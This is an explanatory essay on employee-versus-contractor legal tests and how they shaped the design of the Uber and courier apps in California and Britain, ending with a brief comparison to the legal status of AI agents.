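# How worker classification shaped platform design, and what it predicts for the legal status of AI agents

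## Employee or contractor: the legal tests and why control decides them

Worker classification is the legal decision that someone is an employee, an independent contractor or something in between. An independent contractor runs their own business, such as a plumber with several customers, and is not covered by most employment protections. The distinction is old, but it became commercially important after 2010, when companies such as Uber, Lyft and Deliveroo began assigning driving and delivery work through phone apps and signed up their workers as independent contractors. Many of the workers argued that they were employees, and courts, regulators and legislatures in several countries have disagreed on the question. Because the answer depends partly on how an app sets pay, assigns jobs and monitors people, companies redesigned their apps as the law changed. Lawmakers and scholars now face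 the related question of who is responsible for the actions of AI agents, which are AI systems that act towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction.

### What turns on the decision

Aloisi and a co-author (2017), writing about app-based work, described employee status as a "gateway" to legal rights. In the United States, different laws use different tests to decide who is an employee.

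| Issue | Employee | Independent contractor | Usual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage and overtime | Company owes at least $7.25 an hour under federal law, and time and a half after 40 hours a week | Worker gets what the contract provides | Economic reality (federal law) |
| Payroll tax | Company pays 7.65 per cent and withholds the worker's share | Worker pays both halves, about 15 per cent | Common law |
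| Unemployment and injury insurance | Company pays the premiums | Worker usually goes without or buys cover | Varies by state, often ABC for unemployment |
| Collective bargaining | Federal law protects the right to organise | No such protection, and joint price-setting can breach antitrust law | Common law |
| Injury to an outsider | Company generally pays for negligence on the job | Worker generally pays | Common law |

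As a rough example, suppose a courier earns $36,000 a year and logs in for 50 hours a week, 50 weeks a year. If the law treats her as an employee and counts every logged-in hour as work, the company owes $2,754 in Social Security and Medicare tax and about $42 in federal unemployment tax. It also owes $3,600 in overtime, which is an extra $7.20 (half her average hourly rate) for each of 500 hours, plus $275 in tax on that overtime. The total is about $6,700, nearly 19 per cent on top of her pay.

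The estimate depends on what counts as work. If only engaged time counts (from accepting a job to finishing it) and she has fewer than 40 engaged hours a week, she is owed no overtime and the extra cost falls to about $2,800, or 8 per cent. Neither figure includes state unemployment insurance, injury insurance, health cover or fuel, so the real gap is wider.

### Where the control test came from

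A control test makes a worker's status depend on how far the hiring party directs the work. Courts developed it long before minimum-wage laws existed, to tell servants from independent tradesmen in accident claims. The distinction mattered because of vicarious liability, a duty to pay for harm done by someone else. A master had to compensate people whom a servant injured on the job, but someone who hired an independent tradesman generally did not have to pay for injuries the tradesman caused.

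In the English case *Quarman v Burnett* (1840), two women owned a carriage but hired the horses and a driver from a stable owner. The driver wore a coat and hat that the women kept for him. While he was inside their house putting the hat away, the horses bolted and damaged a stranger's carriage. The court held that the women did not have to pay because the driver's master was the stable owner, who had chosen him, could dismiss him and gave him his orders.

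The US Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Singer Manufacturing Co. v. Rahn* (1889). A man who sold sewing machines for Singer had injured a woman by driving carelessly. He supplied the horse and Singer supplied the wagon, and his contract bound him to work only for Singer and to obey its rules. The court held Singer liable because the company had kept the right to direct how he did the work as well as its result. This rule is sensible because a company that can tell a driver how to drive can also prevent some of his accidents. The driver remained liable too, but the doctrine let the injured person also seek payment from the employer, which was usually richer.

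Labour statutes borrowed the test later, mostly by default. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, the federal minimum-wage and overtime law, defines an employee only as "any individual employed by an employer", so judges had to decide who qualified. For a few years the Supreme Court moved away from the accident cases. *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026), a rule the Department of Labor proposed in February, describes this shift. In 1944 the court read "employee" in collective-bargaining law more broadly than the common law (judge-made law) did. In *United States v. Silk* (1947) it looked to "economic reality" to decide who came under Social Security. It held that men who unloaded coal with their own simple tools were employees, while truck drivers who owned their trucks and hired helpers were independent contractors.

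Congress rejected the broader reading for collective bargaining and Social Security and restored the common-law approach, but it never did the same for the wage law. An American worker can therefore be an independent contractor for tax purposes and an employee for minimum-wage purposes on the same facts.

### Three tests

The common-law test applies whenever a federal statute uses "employee" without a useful definition. Harper, in a law-review comment on gig work, sets out the version the Supreme Court adopted in *Nationwide v. Darden*, a 1992 case about an insurance salesman's retirement benefits. It starts with "the hiring party's right to control the manner and means" of the work. A court then weighs a dozen other facts, among them the skill required, who owns the tools, where the work happens, how long the relationship lasts, whether the hiring party can assign extra jobs, who decides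 the hours, how the worker is paid and whether the work is part of the hiring party's regular business. None of them is decisive. The Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, once used twenty factors and now sorts the evidence into behavioural control, financial control and the type of relationship.

Under the early tax guidance, a right to control was enough, even if the company never used it. In *Cotter v. Lyft*, a California case about Lyft's drivers, a federal judge similarly gave less weight to whether the company's rules were actually mandatory than to whether Lyft could have enforced them. This matters to software companies because a clause in their terms of service can count against them even if they have never invoked it.

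Under the federal wage law, courts apply the economic reality test, which asks whether a worker depends economically on the company for work or is in business for herself. That question has been stable since the 1940s, but the Department of Labor has changed how it describes the factors three times in six years. A 2021 rule gave extra weight to two factors, and a 2024 rule replaced it with six factors of equal weight. The department stopped applying the 2024 rule in its own investigations on 1 May 2025, according to Taft's *Agency Update* (2025). It has since relied on a 2008 fact sheet and a 2019 opinion letter about an app company, according to Mercer's *2026 roundup employer resources on DOL's proposed independent contractor rule* (2026).

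The Department of Labor (2026) announced a final replacement on 19 November 2026. It takes effect on 22 January 2027, so in early December 2026 the 2024 rule is still formally in force while the department enforces something else. The new rule has two "core" factors:

- the nature and degree of control over the work;
- the worker's opportunity for profit or loss, based on initiative or investment.

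Skill, permanence and whether the work is part of an integrated unit of production also count. Under the February wording, which the department modified before finalising it, the worker's status very likely follows the two core factors whenever they agree. Giving those factors priority is contestable because the court in *Silk* wrote that no single factor was controlling, and the 2024 rule applied that sentence literally by weighting the factors equally. The department replies that the two core factors are better evidence of a worker's status but not conclusive. Courts can disagree with the rule, since it is the department's interpretation of the statute, but a company that relies on it in good faith gains a defence. The rule does not change state law or federal tax law.

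The final rule also gives actual practice more weight than what a contract would allow. Authority that a company holds but never uses may therefore count for little under the rule, which is in tension with the common-law cases.

The ABC test is a state-level test, and the strictest of the three. Several states wrote it into their unemployment-insurance laws in the 1930s. The California Supreme Court adopted it for wage claims in its 2018 *Dynamex* decision, and the state's Assembly Bill 5 extended it before a ballot measure, Proposition 22, exempted app-based drivers. The worker is an employee unless the hiring party proves all of the following:

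- **A:** the worker is free from the hiring party's control and direction, both under the contract and in fact;
- **B:** the work is outside the usual course of the hiring party's business;
- **C:** the worker customarily runs an independent trade or business of the same kind.

A company that fails any one limb fails the test. Limb A is entirely about control, but limb B has little to do with it, so a company cannot pass just by reducing its control over workers.

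### One courier app, feature by feature

A hypothetical courier app sets the fee for each delivery, sends fewer offers to couriers who decline too many, removes couriers whose customer ratings drop below a threshold, and requires couriers to wear a branded jacket and book shifts. Couriers use their own bikes and phones. No human supervisor is involved. This is algorithmic management, in which software assigns, prices, monitors or ends work in place of a human manager.

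Under the common law, payment per job points to contractor status, except that the courier had no say in the price. The federal wage test gives price setting more weight. Under the February wording, people who can raise their earnings only by working longer or faster look like employees, while people who profit from judgement or investment look like independent contractors. The company's best answer is to let couriers exercise judgement. In the Department of Labor's *FLSA2019-6* (2019), the opinion letter that still guides enforcement, workers on an unnamed platform weighed the fee, expected time, parking and traffic before taking a job, and the department concluded that they were independent contractors. An app produces similar evidence if it shows the fee and destination before the courier accepts, but evidence of employment if it hides them until afterwards. The company's own spending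 hardly matters. In one of the proposal's examples, the owner of a home-repair app has invested millions, and the worker's opportunity for profit still points to contractor status. Under the ABC test, a fixed fee hurts the company on limb A and probably on limb C, because independent businesses usually set their own prices.

**Acceptance penalties.** A common-law court would ask whether the company can assign additional work, and penalising couriers for declining offers comes close to that. Under the federal rule, the question is who selects the projects. A courier who runs two apps at once has to decline offers on one of them, so the penalty also makes it harder to work for a competitor. The February wording counts an indirect requirement of exclusivity as control. A contract term that lets couriers use rival apps would not fix this, because a contractual freedom means less if the worker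 cannot use it in practice, as Holecek, Kilberg and Kolesk (2026) acknowledge in *How DOL Rule Would Preserve App Based Contractor Work*. They are lawyers at Gibson Dunn, a firm that has represented app companies, and their general view is that the proposal favours contractor status for app work. Under the ABC test, the penalty is evidence on limb A, where the contract and the facts both count.

The effect of ratings is harder to predict. Aloisi argues that Uber in effect made its customers managers of its workforce, with ratings serving as near-constant surveillance. On that view, removing a courier for a low score is supervision followed by dismissal, and a common-law court could well agree. The federal position is more lenient on paper, because the February text treats agreed quality standards as normal between businesses and therefore neutral. But Fisher Phillips' *Department of Labor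 Says Certain Gig Workers Are Contractors* notes that the platform in the 2019 letter did not rate or inspect its workers for quality, and the letter rested partly on that fact. A cautious company might show ratings to customers and let them choose, without removing anyone automatically. A removal threshold is riskier under the ABC test, because the wording of limb A contains no exception for quality standards.

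Uniforms have been weak evidence of employment since the case of the carriage driver's borrowed hat, but requiring one still counts as an instruction about how to work. Under the federal rule, the reason for the requirement matters. *New Independent Contractor Rule Gives Trucking More Clarity* (Lockridge, 2026) explains that requiring truck drivers to meet safety standards generally does not count as control. By the same reasoning, a reflective vest is probably neutral and a jacket with a logo is not. The logo makes it awkward to deliver for a rival in the same hour, and it weakens the claim under limb C that the courier runs a separate business.

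**Shifts.** Of the five features, this one most weakens the company's case that couriers are contractors. Discretion over hours is a standard common-law factor, and setting one's own schedule is the first example of independence in the February text. The 2019 letter stressed that workers had no strict shifts and no minimum amount of work. Couriers who keep regular shifts for years also begin to look like permanent workers. Letting anyone log in but giving the first offers to those who booked ahead is a middle case, and a court would want data on what happens to couriers who never book.

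If the company removes the shifts, the jacket, the penalties and the rating threshold, and shows full job details up front, it has a good case under the common-law test that its workers are contractors, and a better one under the federal rule. Under the ABC test, it still has to prove that deliveries are outside the usual course of its business, which is hard for a delivery company. Uber made a similar argument in *O'Connor v. Uber Technologies*, claiming that it was a technology company and that its drivers did not provide services to it. The judge, applying an older California test, rejected that description and called Uber a transportation company.

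After the redesign, the company still needs couriers on rainy Friday evenings but can no longer order them to work then. It can pay a bonus for those hours instead, which may bring out enough couriers without anything that resembles an instruction. A legal test thus changes a product by changing which ways of steering workers are practical. Four of the five features are software settings, so a company can change them in an afternoon and set them differently in each state.

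It is also why the cases are so hard to decide. The judge in *Cotter* wrote that a jury would be "handed a square peg and asked to choose between two round holes". Both *Cotter* and *O'Connor* settled without a ruling on whether the drivers were employees or contractors.

### The same question about AI agents

Current proposals would fit AI agents into one of three legal categories. As a tool, an AI agent would have no legal standing, and its developer or deployer would be responsible for the results. As a legal agent, it would act for a principal, the person or company that authorised it, and could bind that principal to contracts. As a legal person, it could own property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name, as a company does.

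As with the carriage driver in 1840, the legal category decides who pays an outsider. Suppose an AI agent arranging freight for a shop cancels a stranger's shipment by mistake. If the law treats the AI agent as a tool, the stranger's claim is against the shop or the developer. If it is a legal agent, the claim is against the shop as principal, and the result may depend on whether the AI agent worked more like an employee or a contractor. If it is a legal person, the stranger can claim only the money the AI agent itself holds, which could be nothing.

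## California: Uber gave drivers more control, then took it back

Uber redesigned its California app twice within eighteen months. In the winter of 2019–20, as the state's law on contractors tightened, it let drivers see where a trip was going, turn it down without penalty and, in some places, set their own prices. In spring 2021, about five months after voters exempted it from that law, Uber ended driver pricing and put conditions on the other two freedoms. These changes are unusually well documented, but the pandemic began between them, which makes cause and effect harder to establish.

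### Dynamex and Assembly Bill 5

Dynamex, a courier company, treated its on-demand drivers as employees until 2004, when it relabelled them as contractors to save money. The drivers used their own vehicles and paid the running costs. They could refuse deliveries, choose their routes and deliver for competitors, but they had to wear the company's uniform and tell it when they planned to work.

California courts would previously have weighed such facts under a flexible test with several factors. In April 2018 the state Supreme Court adopted the stricter ABC test for wage claims. Limb B of that test asks whether the work falls outside the usual course of the company's business. The court explained that a plumber who fixes a leak in a shop does work outside the shop's usual business, while a cake decorator who regularly works on a bakery's custom cakes does work that is part of the bakery's.

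Assembly Bill 5, which took effect on 1 January 2020, wrote the test into statute and extended it to unemployment insurance and the rest of the state's labour code. It also let the attorney general and certain city attorneys sue to stop companies from misclassifying workers. The legislature exempted many occupations, including some insurance and fishing work, but not ride-hailing. Uber's chief legal officer had said in September 2019 that the company could still pass the test.

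### What Uber changed

Uber made the first changes in December 2019, and only in California. In an announcement titled *Keeping you in the driver's seat*, it promised drivers that each offer would show the drop-off point, the expected time and distance, and the estimated take-home pay before they accepted. Uber also stopped counting refusals in Uber Pro, its rewards scheme for drivers, where a low acceptance rate had kept people out of the higher tiers. It said it made the changes because of feedback from drivers and new state laws.

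Uber made a second batch of changes on 8 January 2020, a week after the law took effect. Riders now saw an estimated price range instead of a fixed price, and the final bill depended on the actual time and distance. Uber told them by email that the changes were "due to a new state law". The company also capped its fee at 25 per cent on UberX, its standard service, and charged 28 per cent on larger and premium cars.

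Quartz noted that much of this returned the app to how it worked before 2016, when Uber introduced fixed prices. Under fixed prices, riders paid whatever Uber quoted while drivers still earned by time and distance, so Uber kept the difference when the quote was high and lost money when it was low. A percentage fee tied drivers' pay to riders' fares again, which makes the driver look more like a business paying commission to a marketplace.

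Later in January, Uber began a trial at the Santa Barbara, Sacramento and Palm Springs airports (Los Angeles Times, *Uber tests letting some drivers in California set their own fares*, 2020). Drivers there could raise their fares in steps of 10 per cent, up to five times the normal rate. Uber later offered these multipliers more widely.

| | Before December 2019 | During 2020 | From spring 2021 |
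|---|---|---|---|
| Trip details | Driver cannot see drop-off or estimated pay before accepting | Driver sees both on every offer | Driver sees both only after accepting 5 of the last 10 offers |
| Refusing trips | Lowers standing in the rewards scheme | No penalty | Too many refusals hide the trip details |
| Rider's price | Fixed in advance | Estimated range | Fixed in advance |
| Uber's fee on UberX | Rider's price minus driver's pay | 25 per cent | Rider's price minus driver's pay |
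| Who sets the fare | Uber | Uber, with multipliers that drivers choose | Uber |

Chapman (2020), in *California Labor Law Pushes Uber to Change Fare Structure and App Features*, reported that Uber and the delivery company Postmates had also sued to block the law, and that Uber, Lyft and DoorDash were preparing a ballot measure to exempt their drivers from it.

### The redesign in court

On 5 May 2020 California's attorney general and the city attorneys of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco sued Uber and Lyft for misclassifying their drivers. Uber (2020) told the court that it had made "a host of changes to its platform" to comply with the new law, and that drivers set their own prices and controlled their own businesses. On 10 August a judge ordered both companies to stop classifying drivers as contractors, but the companies obtained a stay while they appealed.

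On 22 October 2020, the California Court of Appeal upheld the order in *People v. Uber Technologies, Inc.*, relying on limb B alone. It discussed the redesign only briefly, noting that drivers could choose a fare multiplier but only within limits that Uber set. Uber had also introduced Drive Pass, a subscription that gave drivers a fixed number of trip requests with no extra fee per ride. Requests that a driver rejected still used up the allowance, and Uber had not shown that the passes made up a significant part of its business. The judges accepted that such details might have some bearing on limbs A and C, which concern control and whether the driver runs an independent business. The details did not affect limb B, because Uber was still in the business of providing rides.

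The preliminary ruling left the final decision to a trial, but the judges called the companies' prospects on limb B "daunting". They pointed out that Dynamex's drivers had many of the same freedoms.

The redesign may have helped Uber more in the campaign than in court. Veena Dubal, a law professor and critic of the companies, argued that Uber introduced features drivers would like in order to win their support for the ballot measure. Her argument appears in *Uber reneges on the ‘flexibility’ it gave drivers to win their support* (Hiltzik, 2021), a newspaper column openly hostile to Uber. The dates only partly fit her view, because Uber announced the first changes eleven months before the vote and tied them to the new law from the start.

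### Proposition 22

On 3 November 2020 nearly 60 per cent of voters approved Proposition 22. The companies spent more than $200 million on the campaign, then a national record for a ballot measure, while labour groups spent about $19 million, according to Fox Business' *Uber considers ending fare-setting policy for California drivers* (2021).

The measure replaced the ABC test for app-based drivers with four easier conditions. A driver is a contractor if the company does not:

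- prescribe particular hours or a minimum number of them;
- require the driver to accept any specific job as a condition of keeping access to the app;
- stop the driver from working for rival apps, except while on a job;
- stop the driver from doing other lawful work.

In exchange, the companies owe drivers accident insurance, a contribution to health insurance and a pay floor linked to the minimum wage. In 2021 the full health contribution was about $409 a month, and Hiltzik reported that drivers needed to average 25 hours a week of active driving to get it, not counting time spent waiting for requests. Drivers with coverage through Medicare, Medicaid or a family member could not claim the contribution.

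None of the four conditions concerns prices, commission or destinations, so Uber could set every fare, take a variable share and hide drop-off points without risking its drivers' contractor status. It could even penalise drivers for refusing rides, provided it did not cut off their access to the app.

### The reversal

On 8 April 2021 Uber (2021) told California drivers that it was ending fare multipliers, bringing back fixed rider prices and replacing the 25 per cent fee with a variable one. It argued that the experiment had driven riders away. When the app matched riders with a driver charging more than the normal fare, 80 per cent of them declined and did not request another Uber ride. Cancellations had risen 117 per cent over the year.

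Uber illustrated the new fee with a 20-minute, 10-mile UberX trip in San Francisco. Under the old rules the rider paid $19.10, Uber kept 25 per cent ($4.78) and the driver earned $14.33, allowing for rounding. Under the new rules the driver still earned $14.33, so Uber insisted that this was not a pay cut. But the driver's pay no longer depended on the rider's price, although Uber could add a surge payment (extra pay at busy times). Without a surge payment, Uber would keep $10.67 (43 per cent) if it charged the rider $25, and $1.67 (about 10 per cent) if it charged $16.

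Airport drivers told Hiltzik that pay for trips from the Los Angeles and San Diego airports had fallen from about 60 cents a mile before Proposition 22 to 32 cents. Uber replied that the lower rate was meant to make short and medium trips more consistent and to speed up the queue.

Uber restricted trip details last. From 18 May, drivers saw the fare and destination in advance only if they had accepted at least five of their last ten requests, and cancelling a trip counted as a refusal. A driver who wanted the information therefore had to accept some trips without it. Uber Eats couriers still saw full details for every delivery.

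In early April, Uber told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that a third of its California drivers were refusing more than 80 per cent of requests. Completion rates at the San Francisco and Los Angeles airports were below 60 per cent. The refusal figure does not measure how many riders went without a car, because a request that one driver turns down may go to another a few seconds later. It is also normal for a contractor to turn down unprofitable work. Uber had claimed in court that its drivers had this freedom, but it found the service hard to run once many of them used it.

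### Did the law cause the changes?

The law almost certainly caused the first set of changes. Uber cited it to drivers, to riders and to a judge, and made the changes only in California, where the law applied. Drivers had also been asking for some of these features, but that does not explain why only Californians got them, or why they arrived within weeks of the law taking effect.

Uber said it withdrew the features to make its service more reliable, while critics said it no longer needed to look like a marketplace. Business Insider's *Uber gave drivers more control to prove they're independent* (2021) quoted Harry Campbell, who runs a blog for drivers, saying that after Proposition 22 there was "nothing holding them accountable for these changes". Both accounts can be true, because unreliable service would give Uber a reason to withdraw the features and the ballot measure removed the legal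 reason for keeping them.

The pandemic makes Uber's evidence hard to interpret. Uber measured the 117 per cent rise in cancellations over the year to April 2021, so its baseline was the first weeks of lockdown, when few people were travelling. By spring 2021 riders were returning faster than drivers, many of whom were staying home for fear of infection, so pickup times, which Uber said had risen 56 per cent, would have lengthened whatever the app displayed. Drivers' advocates proposed higher pay as a simpler remedy for the shortage.

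Some evidence does point to the features themselves. The driver shortage was national, yet completion rates at the two California airports were reportedly worse than at any other major US airport. Drivers had said that destinations mattered most at airports, where a three-hour wait might end in a three-minute ride. Once they could see destinations in advance, they had good reason to refuse short trips.

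Lyft is a useful comparison because it faced the same law, lawsuit and pandemic. The California Court of Appeal described both businesses but listed recent changes in practice only for Uber. A driver writing on RideGuru in January 2020 also complained that Lyft was carrying on as usual, although one blogger is weak evidence. In May 2021 Lyft's executives also warned investors of a driver shortage, so Uber's features cannot have been its only cause. A proper test would compare monthly refusals and pickup times at the two companies, but neither published those figures.

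Lyft's experience also shows that the law did not dictate a particular product design. Lyft made no comparable redesign, but it was subject to the same court order and later the same exemption.

If Proposition 22 had failed, Uber might not have kept the 2020 features for long, because the courts had already decided that they made no difference under limb B. Once its drivers were employees, the company would have had little legal reason to let them set prices or refuse trips, and a financial reason to stop them. The strongest causal claim is therefore a narrow one, that the threat of reclassification led Uber to add the features and the exemption made it safe to remove them.

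### The case for contractor status

Uber and Lyft argued that they ran marketplaces in which drivers and riders were both customers. Their expert witnesses compared the apps with eBay and StubHub, which also match buyers with sellers, process payments and collect ratings. The appeal judges found the comparison unconvincing, because Uber and Lyft were involved at every stage of the ride and earned money mainly when drivers carried passengers.

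The argument from flexibility is stronger, and it rests on how drivers use the apps. According to Uber's expert, more than half of its drivers worked 12 hours a week or less, fewer than 20 per cent worked more than 30, and each driver's schedule varied widely from week to week. Lyft's expert testified that a flexible schedule mattered to 91 per cent of its drivers and that more than half of driving sessions lasted less than an hour. She put average earnings in 2019 at more than $20 an hour after vehicle costs, and said that drivers would rarely have qualified for overtime or sick leave as employees.

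The companies commissioned all of this evidence for a lawsuit. It also counts drivers rather than hours, and the minority who drive full time account for a much larger share of rides than of drivers. Overtime pay and health insurance matter most to these full-time drivers. The state submitted statements from some of them describing long days without overtime and difficulty claiming unemployment benefits when the pandemic began.

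Academic research supports the companies on the value of choosing one's own hours. In 2019, M. Keith Chen, a former head of economic research at Uber, and three colleagues published a study that used hourly records of when drivers chose to work to estimate the lowest pay they would accept at different times. Drivers gain the difference between that minimum and what they earn, and the economists estimated that this gain was more than twice as large as it would have been under less flexible arrangements. The data came from Uber, and the result depends on how well the model captures drivers' other options, but a parent who can drive only between school runs would plainly lose a great deal if the work came in fixed shifts.

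The main dispute is whether employment would bring fixed shifts. The California Court of Appeal noted that the order did not stop the companies from letting employees choose their hours, and the California Supreme Court had made the same point in *Dynamex* in 2018. The companies answered that the cost of employing drivers would force them to impose schedules anyway.

Suppose 100 drivers log in on a slow afternoon and there is work for 40. If Uber pays only for engaged time, the other 60 cost it nothing and shorten the wait for riders. If it owes all of them California's 2020 minimum wage of $13 an hour, those 60 cost it $780 an hour. Uber would then want to limit how many people log in, and to stop them from declining trips or running a rival's app while on its payroll. The court was right that the law does not require shifts, and the companies were probably right that paying for waiting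 time would push them toward shifts. They might have used something milder, such as a cap on the number of drivers online.

This evidence concerns hours, however, and Uber's drivers could choose their hours before 2020, during 2020 and after the reversal. They gained and then lost information about trips and influence over prices. The research on flexible schedules therefore doesn't justify withdrawing those features. The campaign used the word "flexibility" for both the choice of hours and these features, which may be why some drivers who had supported Proposition 22 later felt deceived.

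### Bargaining without employee status

Opponents of Proposition 22 argued in court that voters could not use a ballot measure to exclude app-based drivers from workers' compensation (insurance for injuries at work), because the state constitution gives the legislature power over that system. The California Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Castellanos v. State of California* on 25 July 2024, holding that voters share this power with the legislature. It did not rule on whether other parts of the measure restrict the legislature too much, because nobody had raised that issue in the appeal.

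Earlier in the same case, in March 2023, an appeal court upheld most of Proposition 22 but struck out its definition of an amendment, according to California Workplace Law Blog's *California Supreme Court Upholds Proposition 22 as Constitutional* (2024). That definition had covered laws on collective bargaining for drivers, so the legislature would have needed a seven-eighths majority to pass one. After the ruling, it could do so with an ordinary bill.

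The state's original lawsuit also continued after the vote. The parties agreed to dissolve the order against Uber and Lyft because the legal standard had changed, but Proposition 22 did not settle the state's claims for civil penalties and restitution (repayment to drivers) for the years before it passed. In 2023 an appeal court refused to send those claims to private arbitration because the state had never signed the drivers' arbitration agreements.

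In 2025 California passed Assembly Bill 1340, which lets drivers bargain collectively while they remain contractors. According to Leathley (2026), in *California's Lyft and Uber drivers union is official*, legislators and the companies agreed to pass it together with a bill that reduced the insurance ride-hailing companies must provide. An organisation with the support of 10 per cent of active drivers receives a list of all the others with their contact details, and it needs 30 per cent to win recognition (Wolverton, 2026, *SEIU-backed group takes big step in unionizing Uber, Lyft drivers*).

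The California Gig Workers Union reached that threshold in August 2026, and the state labour board certified it on 9 September. Uber welcomed the result, calling the law a "historic compromise" that preserved drivers' independence (Turner, 2026, *California Uber, Lyft drivers win union recognition*). The union still has to survey its members and negotiate a first contract. Lee Martinez, who has driven for Lyft in Sacramento for about nine years, told Leathley that his main worry was the shrinking share of each fare that goes to the driver. Proposition 22 doesn't limit the companies' share, so a cap like the one Uber adopted in January 2020 would now have to come from bargaining or a new law.

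## Britain: Uber's drivers became workers and Deliveroo's riders did not

British employment law, like Italian law, has a category between employee and independent contractor. A "worker" is self-employed but provides services as part of someone else's business. Workers have a right to the minimum wage, paid holiday and protection when they report wrongdoing, but only employees can claim unfair dismissal. Uber's drivers won worker status in 2021. In 2023, riders for the food-delivery company Deliveroo lost a case about union rights, largely because they could send someone else to do their deliveries.

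To count as a worker, a person must have agreed to work for the other party and to do the work personally, and the other party must not be a customer of the person's own business. Nobody disputed that Uber's drivers had to do the driving themselves, so their case depended on whether they worked for Uber or for the passengers.

### The features that made drivers workers

Yaseen Aslam and James Farrar, who drove for Uber in London, won their claim in an employment tribunal in 2016. Uber lost three appeals, the last in the UK Supreme Court, which ruled unanimously in *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others* (2021).

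The judges rejected Uber's argument that it was only the drivers' legal agent, arranging bookings under contracts between drivers and passengers. Uber's terms for passengers described the service that way, but the judges said a company cannot become someone's agent just by claiming to be one, because the principal, here the driver, has to authorise it. The drivers had no written agreement with Uber London, the subsidiary that accepted the bookings, and there was no evidence that they had ever seen the passengers' terms.

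That gap would have been enough to defeat Uber, but the judges also decided that a written contract should not be the starting point. Parliament created the rights to minimum pay and holidays to protect people who depend on a more powerful party, and that party usually writes the contract. The judges therefore looked at how far Uber controlled the work, and emphasised five features.

| Feature | How it worked | Why it counted |
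|---|---|---|
| Pay | Uber set the fares and its own fee; drivers could charge less but not more | Any discount came out of the driver's pocket |
| Contract terms | Uber wrote the terms for drivers and passengers | Drivers had no say in them |
| Accepting trips | Drivers saw the destination only at pickup; those with acceptance rates under 80 per cent received warnings, and could then be logged off for ten minutes if they declined three trips in a row | Being locked out cost drivers money, much like docked pay |
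| Doing the work | Uber vetted cars, suggested routes and removed drivers whose ratings stayed below 4.4 | Uber used ratings to manage drivers, not to help passengers choose one |
| Customers | The app hid contact details, and Uber banned contact after a trip except to return lost property | Drivers could not build up customers of their own |

Drivers chose their own hours and could work for competitors, but the judges held that this did not determine their status while they were working. Once logged in, a driver could earn more only by working longer and continuing to meet Uber's standards.

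The judges contrasted Uber with hotel booking websites. A hotel sets its own price, decides what kind of stay to offer and can deal directly with a guest next time, and the website publishes ratings to help customers choose. These features come close to specifying a platform whose suppliers would be independent, and a ride-hailing app that had them would look very different from Uber's. In California, Uber had compared itself to eBay and StubHub, without success.

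Uber also argued that licensing rules required it to exercise some of its control over drivers. The judges said this was no reason to give that control less weight.

Uber had already stopped hiding destinations and penalising refusals in California, though it restricted those freedoms there weeks after the British ruling. In Britain, it first responded that the decision covered only "a small group of drivers using the Uber app in 2016". According to Stevens & Bolton's *Landmark ruling for gig economy*, a law firm's account of the case, Uber added that drivers could now see the price and destination of their trips. This answered part of the third point in the table, but seeing the price did not give drivers a say in it.

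### What Uber paid, and the time it left out

On 16 March 2021, less than a month after the court ruling, Uber announced that it would treat all 70,000 of its British drivers as workers, with a minimum of £8.72 an hour from the next day (Milligan, 2021, *Uber grants 70,000 U.K. drivers worker rights after court ruling*). According to Uber's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, the company tops up a driver's weekly earnings if they fall below the minimum after vehicle costs, adds 12.07 per cent for holidays (5.6 weeks of leave divided by the remaining 46.4 weeks of the year), and contributes 3 per cent to a pension if the driver contributes 5 per cent. Couriers for Uber Eats, its food-delivery service, do not receive these benefits.

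Uber pays the minimum wage only for engaged time, not for the wait between trips. The Supreme Court had upheld a broader definition of working time, under which drivers were working whenever they were logged in, inside their licensed area and willing to accept trips. The App Drivers and Couriers Union, which Aslam and Farrar founded, said that drivers would still be 40 to 50 per cent short (Computer Weekly's *Uber classifies drivers as workers after Supreme Court ruling*).

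Suppose a driver is logged in for 40 hours and engaged for 24 of them, a utilisation rate of 60 per cent. Uber guarantees the driver £209, while a guarantee covering every logged-in hour would be £349. The shortfall is 40 per cent, the same as the share of time spent waiting, and it affects only drivers who earn less than £349.

Uber says it does not pay drivers while they wait because they do not have to accept trips. The judges rejected this argument on the 2016 facts because Uber told new drivers that going on duty meant being "willing and able to accept trip requests", and then locked out those who kept refusing. They inferred a minimum obligation to accept work from the thresholds in Uber's software. If Uber removed the penalties, it would have a better argument for not paying for waiting time.

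The judgment also gave Uber's position some support. The judges found it difficult to say that a driver was at Uber's disposal while also waiting for jobs from a rival, and called this a question of fact and degree. The tribunal had heard no evidence of any competing app in London in 2016, but by 2021 Uber's chief executive was pointing out that many drivers worked with several operators. The ruling does not explain how companies should divide the minimum wage for an hour a driver spends waiting on three apps, though it would be odd for each to owe the full amount or for none to owe anything.

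### Pay set by algorithm

Uber used to pay British drivers by time and distance, and took a fixed commission of 20 and later 25 per cent. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and had extended it to the whole country by that summer. Software now sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Uber does not show drivers what the passenger paid, and it forbids them to ask.

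The Supreme Court ruling may have made this change easier, because Uber no longer had to persuade British courts that its drivers ran their own businesses. But the ruling was probably not the main cause, since Uber had already introduced a variable fee in California after winning its exemption there.

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) measures the effects using records from Uber's own systems. British data-protection law lets people request the data a company holds about them. The University of Oxford researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange, a campaign group led by Farrar, and 258 drivers shared records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The researchers divided each driver's weekly payments by hours worked, counting hours under both Uber's definition and the tribunal's. Because the records had no trip numbers, they used timestamps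 to match fares to driver payments and estimate Uber's share.

From 2020 to 2024, drivers earned an average of £29.46 an hour on Uber's definition of working time and £15.98 on the tribunal's, before fuel, insurance and maintenance. The gap implies that drivers spent about 46 per cent of their logged-in time waiting, which fits the union's 2021 estimate.

| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
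| Pay per logged-in hour, adjusted for inflation | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per engaged hour, adjusted for inflation | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's average share of a fare (mean) | 25 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Uber's median share | 25 per cent | 29 per cent |
| What Uber kept per driver per hour on trips | £8.47 | £11.70 |

Between the year before the change and the year after it, pay fell by 14 per cent per logged-in hour but only 3 per cent per engaged hour, so most of the loss came from longer waits. Of 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

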